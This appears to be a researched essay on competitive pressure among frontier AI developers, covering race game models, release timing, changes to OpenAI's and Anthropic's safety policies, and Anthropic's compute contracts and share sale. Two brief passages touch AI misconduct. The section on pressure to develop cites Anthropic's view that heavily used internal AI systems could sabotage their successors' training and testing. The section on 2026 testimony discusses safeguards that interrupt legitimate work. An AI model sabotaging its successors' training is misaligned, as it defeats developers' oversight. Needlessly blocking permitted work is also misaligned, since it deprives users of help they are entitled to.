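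If a company can hide a new model until it goes on sale, it can build a lead before its rival reacts. For some levels of danger, this delay breaks an agreement that would have held if the companies could see each other's unreleased models.

Quick detection can also tempt each company to let the other stop first. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study companies that cannot be sure their rival would ever stop. Both race until disaster if they have very little trust, but with more trust they may either stop at once or race to disaster. In this middle range of trust, somewhat faster detection can undo an agreement to stop, because each company prefers to keep going until it sees the other stop. If detection is fast enough, a company loses so little by stopping first that the agreement holds again.

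### When does safety research lower the risk?

A company can respond to safer technology by using a more powerful version of it. Suppose a company can release a limited model with a 2% risk of disaster or a powerful one with a 10% risk. The powerful model would earn the company $3 billion more, but a disaster would cost it $50 billion. The extra 8 percentage points of risk would cost $4 billion on average, which is more than the extra earnings, so the company releases the limited model.

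If safety research lowers the powerful model's risk to 7%, the extra risk costs only $2.5 billion, so the company switches to that model and the risk of disaster rises from 2% to 7%. If the research instead lowers the risk to 1%, the company also switches, but everyone is safer than before. If the company was already going to release the powerful model, any reduction in that model's risk helps.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) models two countries competing over a dangerous technology. Competitors may take more risks when the technology becomes safer, which the paper calls risk compensation. When competitors are still holding back the riskiest versions, risk compensation can reduce or reverse the benefit of making those versions safer.

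Faster safety research can also make it easier to slow down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a company that keeps pace with safety research gives up less growth when that research moves quickly. Suppose that developing at full speed raises a company's own profit by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%. The table shows which outcomes are stable for different yearly risks of disaster, assuming the risk is constant whenever a company is ahead of safety research.

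| Speed of safety research | Only racing | Racing or pacing | Only pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of full development speed | Below 5% | 5–10% | Above 10% |
| Nine tenths of full speed | Below 1% | 1–2% | Above 2% |

In the lowest range, both companies can expect to earn more if both race than if both keep pace with safety research, so neither wants an agreement to slow down. The middle range resembles a stag hunt. In the highest range, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing, because the danger depends only on the most advanced company. In the two-company game, by contrast, a rival's early release creates the danger even if the other company slows down.

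Safety research also needs time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI systems improve twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation for safety work before the next replaces it. In the model in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64%, and a disaster caused by any of three competing labs ruins all three.

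The racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75% probability of disaster. Making every lab devote 25% of its compute to safety, instead of 5%, lowers that probability only to about 54%. If the labs chose a common pace that was best for all of them, they would take 69 months and the probability of disaster would be about 4%.

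These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and set the strength of competition so that racing labs would move that fast. The comparison still shows why a safety budget may be a poor substitute for time.

### Leads that grow

A company can use its best model to help develop the next one, so whoever has the best model may also do the fastest research. A small lead could then grow instead of shrinking.

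In Gan's model, AI assistance makes research ten times as fast at the end of the 18 months as at the beginning, for the same amount of compute. The first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half about three. A follower that repeated the leader's path three months later would start when the leader had covered about 4% of the scale, but would be only about halfway when the leader finished. If the follower had as much compute as the leader on every date, it would be about 71% of the way when the leader finished.

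A growing lead makes being first more valuable and makes it harder for a careful company to catch up. In the two-company game, suppose the winner's prize rises from $10 billion to $15 billion and the careful company's chance of winning falls from 20% to 10%. Releasing early while the rival waits then raises a company's chance of winning from 50% to 90%, which is worth 0.4 × $15 billion, or $6 billion, before counting the danger. An expected loss of $4 billion no longer deters the company from releasing early, so the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

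Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that countries only months behind on AGI could stay behind permanently, and that any arms-control agreement would therefore be very unstable. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, quotes the passage.

But AI-assisted research may also increase the danger, because people have less time to check each new system. In the example, the game becomes a stag hunt again if the expected loss rises above $6 billion. A lead also grows only if followers cannot copy what the leader learns. In Gan's model, if every lab published its findings immediately, no lab could get ahead and they would all slow to the pace best for the group. Today's followers copy published methods and distil rivals' models, but with a delay that could matter much more if progress sped up.

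Companies that fall behind may take the greatest risks. Stafford and colleagues find that a trailing country cuts corners if it is very hostile to the leader and close enough to have a chance. Otherwise it holds back until it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) similarly reports that people playing a race game chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, though they also responded to their opponent's last move. The players had far less to lose than a real company, so the experiment is weak evidence about how executives would behave.

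### Is a dangerous race worth winning?

The researcher Katja Grace has argued for years that the AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma, since a company gains nothing by winning if its own AI then destroys it. The LessWrong post shows when this objection applies. Suppose winning is worth *W*, a disaster means a loss of *D* and has probability *q*, and nobody gains or loses if nobody builds the AI. A company whose rival has stopped can then expect (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* from building, which is a loss when *q* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*).

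If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a company should stop when the probability of disaster is above 10%, provided its rival stops too. If a disaster is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability of an AI takeover at 10% or more, so by this reasoning they should prefer to stop if everyone else does. One reader replied that an individual leader might value winning far more than this, for example because advanced AI could save them from dying of old age.

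In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that even an enormous shared disaster does not deter racing. In the two-company game, if the rival is certain to release early, releasing early is worth $3 billion more than waiting at both levels of danger, because the company's expected loss from a disaster is the same either way. Making the disaster worse therefore does not change the comparison.

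Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly find that, with enough competitors, firms race even if they expect that reaching AGI will do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

Grace's objection holds only if the rival might stop, while Tan assumes the rival will continue. Tan also assumes that coming second is worth almost nothing and that waiting does not make a disaster less likely. Katzke and Futerman (2024) side with Grace and call the race between countries to build superintelligence a trust dilemma. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, as supporters of racing believe, racing to build it could provoke a war.

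A single optimist can undermine this kind of trust. If four companies put the probability of disaster at 20% and a fifth puts it at 1%, the first four may want to stop while the fifth wants to continue. In Polborn's model, the most reckless competitor alone determines which levels of risk are stable.

### Liability, reputation and customers

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued in 2019 that companies have commercial reasons to be careful, because customers want products that work and courts can make companies pay for harm, but warned that competition could weaken these incentives.

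Companies can lose more than they gain by skipping safety precautions if customers are likely to find out. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models companies that share a market in proportion to how fast they develop, and a company earns nothing in a round if customers discover that it ignored safety. Suppose skipping precautions makes a company 50% faster, which gives it 60% of the market against a careful rival instead of 50%. If the chance of discovery is above one in six, the company should expect to earn less than it would by being careful, even before counting any lasting loss of trust. But the prize for finishing first could still make the risk worthwhile.

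Liability discourages early releases because only the careless company pays. In the two-company game, an expected penalty above $3 billion for each early release would make both companies wait, whatever each expected the other to do. Tan recommends private liability for this reason, and also recommends that the winner share its prize. If the winner had to give the loser a quarter of the $10 billion prize, the advantage of releasing early would fall from $3 billion to $1.5 billion.

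A court cannot collect damages after human extinction, and even a smaller disaster could cost more than a company owns. Tan replies that liability can still deter a company, because the company cannot know in advance whether a failure would cause extinction or be small enough to leave it facing a lawsuit.

Customers reward a company for making its AI safer only when they notice the difference. A business will pay more for an AI agent that makes fewer mistakes, but the same agent might also help a stranger design a weapon without causing its paying customers any trouble. Companies therefore have a stronger commercial incentive to prevent frequent, visible faults than to prevent the rare disasters that most race models describe.

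### Races that start with a belief

In a stag hunt, companies can start a race just by expecting one. With an expected loss of $4 billion, each company in the example will wait only if it is more than 75% sure that its rival will wait too. If each puts the chance at 60%, both release early, even though each would have preferred that both wait. Each then sees the other's release as proof that it was right to release early.

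Overestimating a rival's ability can have a similar effect. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that it may lead a competitor to spend too much on capability and too little on safety, and they give the example of the race to build the first nuclear bomb. American scientists hurried partly because they feared a German bomb, but the German project was far behind.

People who call an AI race inevitable may help to cause it, but only if the companies are in a stag hunt, where each would wait if it expected the other to wait. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company would release early even if it were certain that the other was waiting.

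## How much do rivals' releases change what companies do?

A rival's release can change an AI company's priorities within days, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both made some of their safety promises conditional on what competitors do. Rivals have less effect on release dates, because a company cannot release a model it has not finished training. A rival's release can bring the date forward by weeks, but hardly by more.

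### How often new flagships appear

The table lists the main launches of the three companies' flagships, their most capable models on general sale. It leaves out some versions, such as GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

| Company | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 (February), o3 (April), GPT-5 (August), GPT-5.1 (November), GPT-5.2 (December) | GPT-5.4 (March), GPT-5.6 (July), GPT-6 Astra (September), GPT-6.2 Astra (November) |
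| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February), Opus 4 (May), Opus 4.1 (August), Opus 4.5 (November) | Opus 4.6 (February), Fable 5 (June), Opus 5 (July), Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 (by October) |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (April), Gemini 3 Pro (November) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (February), Gemini 4 Argon (October) |

Anthropic's launches have come closer together. In 2025 they were three months apart. In the eight months after Opus 4.5, Anthropic launched Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, Fable 5 and Opus 5, or about one every seven weeks.

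OpenAI's pace changed less. The gaps between its releases averaged 2.5 months in 2025 and at most 2.2 months from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra, counting GPT-5.3. Leaving out o3, which belonged to a separate line of reasoning models, raises the 2025 average to 3.3 months and makes the change look larger. The Google models in the table came seven, three and eight months apart, so they show no trend.

Shorter gaps between releases do not have to mean faster progress, because companies may partly be selling the same progress in smaller steps. OpenAI explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that reasoning methods let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run.

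### Why a cluster of releases proves little

All three companies launched a flagship model in November 2025. Development takes many months, so none of them can have built its model in response to the others' launches. At most, one of them changed its launch date.

Some releases would cluster even if the companies ignored one another. Suppose each of the three releases a model every 60 days, on unrelated schedules. After any release, the chance that a particular rival follows within a week is 7/60, or 12%. The chance that at least one of the two rivals follows is 22% within a week and 41% within two weeks. The companies would make about 18 releases a year in total, and a rival would follow within a week after about four of them.

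Companies may also finish models at similar times because they get new chips or learn of new methods at similar times. To show that one release caused another, an observer needs to know what the second company had planned before the first release.

### OpenAI's "code red"

The best-documented reaction began on 1 December 2025, shortly after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, when Sam Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a "code red" and calling for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that he told them to delay other projects, including AI agents and advertising. Google had declared its own code red three years earlier, when ChatGPT seemed to threaten its search business (Goldman, 2025).

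OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo. The Verge reported, in a piece reposted in Techyes' *Openai gpt 5 2 release date code red google response*, that OpenAI had planned to launch the model later in December but moved the date forward under pressure from competitors. But Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular".

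*OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports that, according to OpenAI's executives, outside customers had been testing GPT-5.2 for several weeks, so the model must have existed before the code red memo. OpenAI had long been building the model, but the code red may have led it to launch a week or two early, so the two accounts can both be partly true. Simo had a reason to play down the pressure, and The Verge relied on unnamed sources.

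The effect on OpenAI's priorities is much clearer than that on the release date. Simo confirmed that ChatGPT had received more resources, and the delayed projects included advertising, a possible new source of income. Yet OpenAI was already testing GPT-5.2, which matched or beat human experts 70.9% of the time on OpenAI's own test of professional work, against 53.3% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Altman later said that Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than he had feared and that he expected the code red to end in January, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*.

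### Testimony from 2026

Most of the evidence from 2026 is people describing pressure, rather than records of companies moving a launch. In February, Dario Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In a July statement about the need to be able to slow progress, employees of frontier companies described every company as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Leo Gao of OpenAI went further and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race" (quoted in Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

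The State of AI reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who announced in September that he was leaving Anthropic, said the company's safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. His account carries some weight because he had joined Anthropic for its reputation for safety and had no obvious reason to excuse the company. Executives have a reason to blame competition, since it makes a profitable choice look forced.

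Competitors sometimes move in different directions. When OpenAI and Anthropic both released models at the start of September 2026, OpenAI warned customers that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. Anthropic advertised 85% fewer interruptions for medical and biological questions and, for some users, about 60% fewer per session in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) links Anthropic's friendlier tone to its coming share sale.

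A filter can interrupt fewer requests without weakening protection. Suppose a filter stops 1,000 harmless requests and 10 dangerous ones. If a more accurate filter stops 150 harmless requests and the same 10 dangerous ones, interruptions fall by 84% with no loss of safety. A customer cannot tell from the percentages alone whether Anthropic made its filters more accurate or more permissive.

### Less time for safety testing

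The Decoder cites reports from spring 2025 that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. A shorter review is not necessarily weaker, because software can run many tests at once. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had built automated tests to keep up with more frequent releases and that experts would still carry out slower, deeper checks.

Some tests cannot go faster, however. Anthropic (2026) supported a laboratory trial of whether its models help people with dangerous biological work, and found that more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. With a new flagship every seven weeks, three or four newer ones would be out by the end of a six-month trial. A company must then rely on quicker tests, wait for the result, or add safeguards without knowing whether they are needed. Anthropic says it has done the last of these.

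Frequent testing can also make testing less careful. Anthropic used to require a comprehensive assessment after every three months of accumulated improvements to a model. In October 2024 it extended this to six months, because the shorter period had led its teams to test often rather than thoroughly.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for preventing severe harm from its models. Since April 2025, it has included a clause for the case in which another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI may then adjust its own requirements, but it has promised that it would first:

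- confirm rigorously that the risks have really changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its own safeguards at a more protective level, presumably than the rival's.

The third condition suggests the reasoning behind the clause. Suppose a rival's unprotected model raises the chance of a biological attack by two percentage points. A second unprotected model might add only half a point, because most people who want such help can already get it from the first. Strict safeguards on the second model would then drive away as many customers as they would have before the rival's release, but prevent less harm.

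The weakness of this argument is that every later company can use it. Each adds only a little risk to what is already there, so the first careless developer lowers the standard for all the others. OpenAI's fourth condition limits how far its safeguards could fall, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions. Fortune (2025) lists among the clause's critics Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival.

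### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a safety promise from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version, from September 2023, the company had promised to pause development and release if its models approached a new level of danger before it had adequate safeguards. Jared Kaplan told *TIME*, as quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

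Anthropic argued in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, so it was preparing for future competition rather than responding to a particular release.

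The company also had reasons other than competition. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. Some safeguards were also more than any single company could put in place alone. The research organisation RAND had described the strictest level of security against theft by governments as "currently not possible".

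The policy now contains three commitments that depend on competitors. Two apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that either could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or appear to have doubled the pace of AI progress by helping with research.

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it promises |
|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
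| Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these covers a close competitor with weak safeguards, which is the situation most like a race. Anthropic added in April that it might pause in other cases too, and in the current text it says it would "strongly consider" doing so, which leaves the decision to its own judgement. The second promise does not apply if even one relevant competitor is careless.

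A promise to wait if others wait suits a stag hunt, in which each company prefers to be careful as long as its rivals are. But Anthropic requires "clear" or "strong" evidence about its rivals, and companies keep their unreleased models secret, so without inspections Anthropic may rarely have enough evidence to trigger the first two promises.

Critics disagree about how much Anthropic's policy change matters. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that the company is giving up on hard commitments, but he prefers an open admission to a promise it would quietly break later. According to Frontier Voices, Chris Painter of METR called the change a shift into "triage mode" and warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows without any single moment that raises the alarm. Amodei has defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility.

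The policy is still in use. Anthropic activated part of it in November 2026, shortly before its share sale, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Tegmark and the Future of Life Institute still condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build itself.

### Models held back and revenue given up

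Companies do not release every model as soon as they can sell it. Anthropic gave only selected customers access to Claude Mythos Preview. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that the model had revealed very real cybersecurity risks that could disrupt banks, critical infrastructure and national security. Anthropic still earned some revenue from the model, charging those customers more than twice the price of Fable 5.

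In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) claims that Anthropic has many times "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He had given examples in an October reply to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, including the delay of Mythos, strict biological safeguards, support for California's AI safety law and a refusal to sell to companies based in China.

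Calvin had listed actions that point the other way, including compute deals worth $500 billion, heavy spending on speeding up AI research and the weakened safety policy. Amodei answered that the deals and the spending were ordinary business and predated his call to slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that Anthropic's choices cost it a lot, but thinks other considerations compelled several of them. Nobody outside the company can check how much it gave up, because that would require knowing what it would otherwise have sold.

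Rivals can also push one another towards caution. Within a few months of Anthropic's first safety policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. Amodei says recruitment helps spread such practices. When new employees say they joined because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it.

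He believes this influence is strongest when Anthropic is in the lead, though he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Under his theory, a safety-minded company such as Anthropic has a reason to keep up with its rivals even if it is willing to give up some revenue.

### Pressure to release and pressure to develop

A company that delays releasing a model can still train the next one. Suppose it finishes a model in January, delays the release until April to improve its safeguards, and needs six months to train the next model. If it starts that training in January, the next model is ready in July, as it would have been without the delay. If it waits until April, the next model is ready in October. Customers see the same three-month delay in both cases, but the company's progress slows only if it delays the training too.

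An unreleased model can even speed up a company's own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how AI agents already run code and take over hours of work from the company's staff. According to Calvin's list, Claude now leads 26% of AI development tasks. A model that a company keeps to itself earns nothing from customers, but it may still help the company stay ahead.

Withholding a model from the public protects against misuse by customers, but the model can still be dangerous if the company uses it internally. Anthropic's policy identifies AI systems used heavily inside AI companies as the most likely near-term source of sabotage, because they could interfere with the training and testing of their successors.

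Anthropic's public statements suggest that it finds the pressure to develop harder to resist than the pressure to release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned in September that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" could make AI's risks worse, and called for capabilities to improve more slowly. But the only step he committed Anthropic to take alone was giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. He argued that developers could slow down together "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which implies that a company slowing down alone would lose some.

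Mowshowitz similarly reads Anthropic's prospectus, published the following month, as saying that the company will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. Yet the prospectus also warns investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the public's. This allows it to give up some profit for safety, but does not specify how much.

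Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote in September that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes. But rivals can't easily tell whether OpenAI or Anthropic is acting on such statements. If a competitor releases nothing for six months, it may have slowed down, or it may be using its best model to build the next one.

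## Do compute contracts and investors oblige companies to keep going?

A developer that slows down still has to pay for the computing capacity it has already ordered. By November 2026 Anthropic had promised its suppliers about $900 billion, or eleven times its annualized October revenue. The contracts don't require it to train new models. But it can keep paying only if its revenue grows a lot, which is hard without new models because customers soon switch to better ones.

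### Contracts that charge for unused chips

Under a take-or-pay contract, a customer promises to spend a minimum amount and pays the difference if it uses less. A company that promises $10 billion and uses $7 billion worth of capacity still owes the other $3 billion. The supplier can borrow against that promise to build a data centre, and the customer gets a secure supply at a lower price.

Anthropic has promised to spend minimum amounts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, but its contracts with SpaceXAI, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, are easier to leave. The table combines the terms described in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) with the updated amounts in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

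| Supplier | Amount | Ends | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | After a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | After a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Mid-2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

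The three minimums total about $34 billion a year if spread evenly over their terms. SpaceXAI will charge more, about $3.1 billion a month ($37 billion a year) once it delivers all the capacity, but only for as long as both sides want to continue.

Compute costs more on short-term contracts than on long-term ones, so a company has to pay extra to stay free to slow down.

Because Anthropic has to order capacity years ahead, it may order too little and lose customers to competitors, or too much and be unable to pay. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that the company plans around a forecast near the 10th percentile, so it expects about a 90% chance of doing better.

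### Why the reported totals differ

Press reports have given very different totals for Anthropic's commitments. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, gave $518 billion a month before the company published its prospectus. Later totals differ mainly in which contracts they include:

| Total | What it includes |
|---|---|
| At least $475 billion | Cloud computing purchases in the October prospectus |
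| $630 billion | Seven large contracts for cloud services and equipment leases |
| Up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases and chip leases |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases disclosed on 2 November |
| $900.9 billion | The same, updated on 10 November |

The $475 billion and $750 billion figures come from Kahn, and the $630 billion from Tully. Mowshowitz put the October total at roughly $800 billion. The four suppliers in the first table account for $389.9 billion of the $475 billion, counting Google at its October minimum of $114.5 billion. Most of the rest probably goes to two smaller suppliers, Nscale and Lambda.

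Even the largest total excludes the $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements without a fixed price, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Most of this is for Google's own AI chips, which suppliers are to deliver between 2028 and 2031.

However, about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is not fixed, because it belongs to agreements that one side can already end or that depend on conditions such as the supplier finding a loan or a building. That leaves about $680 billion. If the $213.8 billion does not include the SpaceXAI contracts, up to $120 billion more is optional, and the fixed part could be as low as $560 billion. Tully's figures suggest a smaller fixed amount, $441 billion, but they cover only the seven contracts.

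Anthropic expects to pay $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045.

Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than it has. In June 2026 the company had contracts for about $10.8 billion of future sales, only 15% of what it expects to pay suppliers in the year to September 2027. Most of its revenue comes from customers who pay by use and can leave at short notice. But Rijo reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier.

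### How much revenue do the contracts require?

Spread evenly from October 2026 to the end of 2030, the $451.6 billion comes to about $106 billion a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's costs other than compute were about a third of its revenue, excluding the unusual charge for matching donations. If that share stays the same, two thirds of revenue is available for compute, and the company would need about $159 billion in revenue a year to break even, about twice its October rate of $80 billion.

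Gross margin determines how much of this compute is left for research. If revenue were $159 billion and gross margin were 85%, serving customers would take $24 billion of compute a year and leave $82 billion. At a 60% margin, it would leave $42 billion. At 33%, OpenAI's reported margin for 2025, serving customers would take all of it.

OpenAI's commitments are less clear. Sam Altman said in November 2025 that they came to about $1.4 trillion over eight years, or $175 billion a year on average. In February 2026, CNBC reported that the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion in compute spending by 2030, which averages $120 billion a year over five years. The two figures may not count the same things, but the difference suggests that much of the $1.4 trillion was planned spending rather than a fixed obligation.

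If OpenAI spent a third of its revenue on other costs, it would need $180 billion a year in revenue to pay for the smaller plan. Its annualised revenue in September 2026 was $40 billion.

### Where the suppliers get their money

Large cloud companies used to pay for data centres with cash from their existing businesses. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. A company that invests more than its operating cash flow has to use its savings, borrow or sell shares.

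The Bank of England estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

Some suppliers also invest in their customers. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under a March 2026 agreement, and Amazon bought about $5 billion under one signed in April. Anthropic can spend the money on their computing services, so part of it may return to them as revenue. Sales that a supplier's own investment paid for can then look like evidence of demand from AI users. The circular part is limited, however, since Google's $10 billion is only 8% of the minimum that Anthropic has promised to spend with it.

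Suppliers can also guarantee loans. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a company set up to buy Google's AI chips with $34.5 billion of borrowed money and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which profits from these chips, guarantees $30 billion of the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the chips sold. Broadcom then covers what the lenders are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion.

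Lenders charged 5.75% interest on most of the guaranteed debt and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee. Broadcom's guarantee explains only part of the difference, because the guaranteed lenders also get their money back first.

Lenders provided nearly $50 billion, including loans for five data centres, for a project that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute.

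Conditions have since become harder for smaller suppliers. *The AI boom’s next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, October 2026) reported growing fear and exasperation among lenders. Patience noted in November that bonds of the computing company CoreWeave yielded about 15%, that Lambda had missed a deadline to secure a building, and that up to $44.6 billion of Anthropic's contract with Nscale depended on financing that nobody had yet found. Epoch AI's conclusion may still hold for developers whose suppliers have strong finances or a guarantor.

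### How a fall in expected growth would spread

In November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Bank put the largest cloud companies' total exposure at just over $4 trillion. That figure includes their debts, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, so it is not a forecast of losses.

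If investors decided that Anthropic would grow much more slowly than they had thought, its shares would fall and it would look for costs to cut. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) predicts that Anthropic would drop SpaceXAI's capacity first. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. SpaceX would lose that income but still have the chips and any debt it took on to buy them.

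Lenders would then become more cautious about other data centres. Suppliers that had not yet arranged loans might be unable to build, and they would order fewer chips. Chipmakers' profits and share prices would fall, even though Anthropic had not missed a payment.

If Anthropic did stop paying, Google would lose a large customer and its stake in Anthropic would lose value. Google might also have to pay rent on data centres, because it has guaranteed leases held by Fluidstack, which supplies capacity to Anthropic. Broadcom would have to honour its guarantee just as demand for its chips was falling. Guarantees make each loan safer for the lender, but they concentrate losses in companies that depend on the same boom.

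Banks, insurers and investment funds would bear some of the losses too. The Bank of England warned in its *Financial Stability Report* (2025) that about half of AI infrastructure spending over the next five years would need outside financing, mostly debt, so a fall in share prices could lead to losses on loans.

### What shareholders reward

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, raising about $81.3 billion. It sold about 980 million shares, after first planning to sell 825 million at $70 to $78. The share price rose 17% on the first day, according to the Associated Press. Fortune reported that the price fell below $83 within a week but was about 45% above the offer price by 4 December.

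At $83 a share, investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, or 19 times its yearly revenue at October's rate. Only rapid growth could justify that price. Suppose that in five years Anthropic keeps 25 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, and investors then value it at 25 times its yearly profit. To give today's buyers a return of 10% a year, it would have to be worth about $2.4 trillion by then, which requires yearly revenue of about $387 billion. If investors came to expect only $300 billion, the shares would immediately fall 22%, even if current sales had not changed.

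If Anthropic's share price falls, the company keeps the money it has already raised, but it has to sell more shares to raise a given amount, and the shares that employees receive as pay are worth less.

Some of Anthropic's other funding depends directly on growth. Google has offered up to $20 billion more if Anthropic meets revenue targets and conditions in certain compute contracts. Amazon has offered up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Anthropic could do without this money for some time, but it might lose both offers if it decided to slow down.

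OpenAI probably depends more on investors. It planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, more than its annualised revenue in September. It is also preparing to list its shares, and Reuters reported in October 2025 that it might seek a valuation of up to $1 trillion.

### Limits on shareholders' power

Anthropic's ordinary shareholders cannot vote out its leaders for slowing down. The seven co-founders control a company that holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, according to Anthropic's prospectus. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects and removes a majority of the board.

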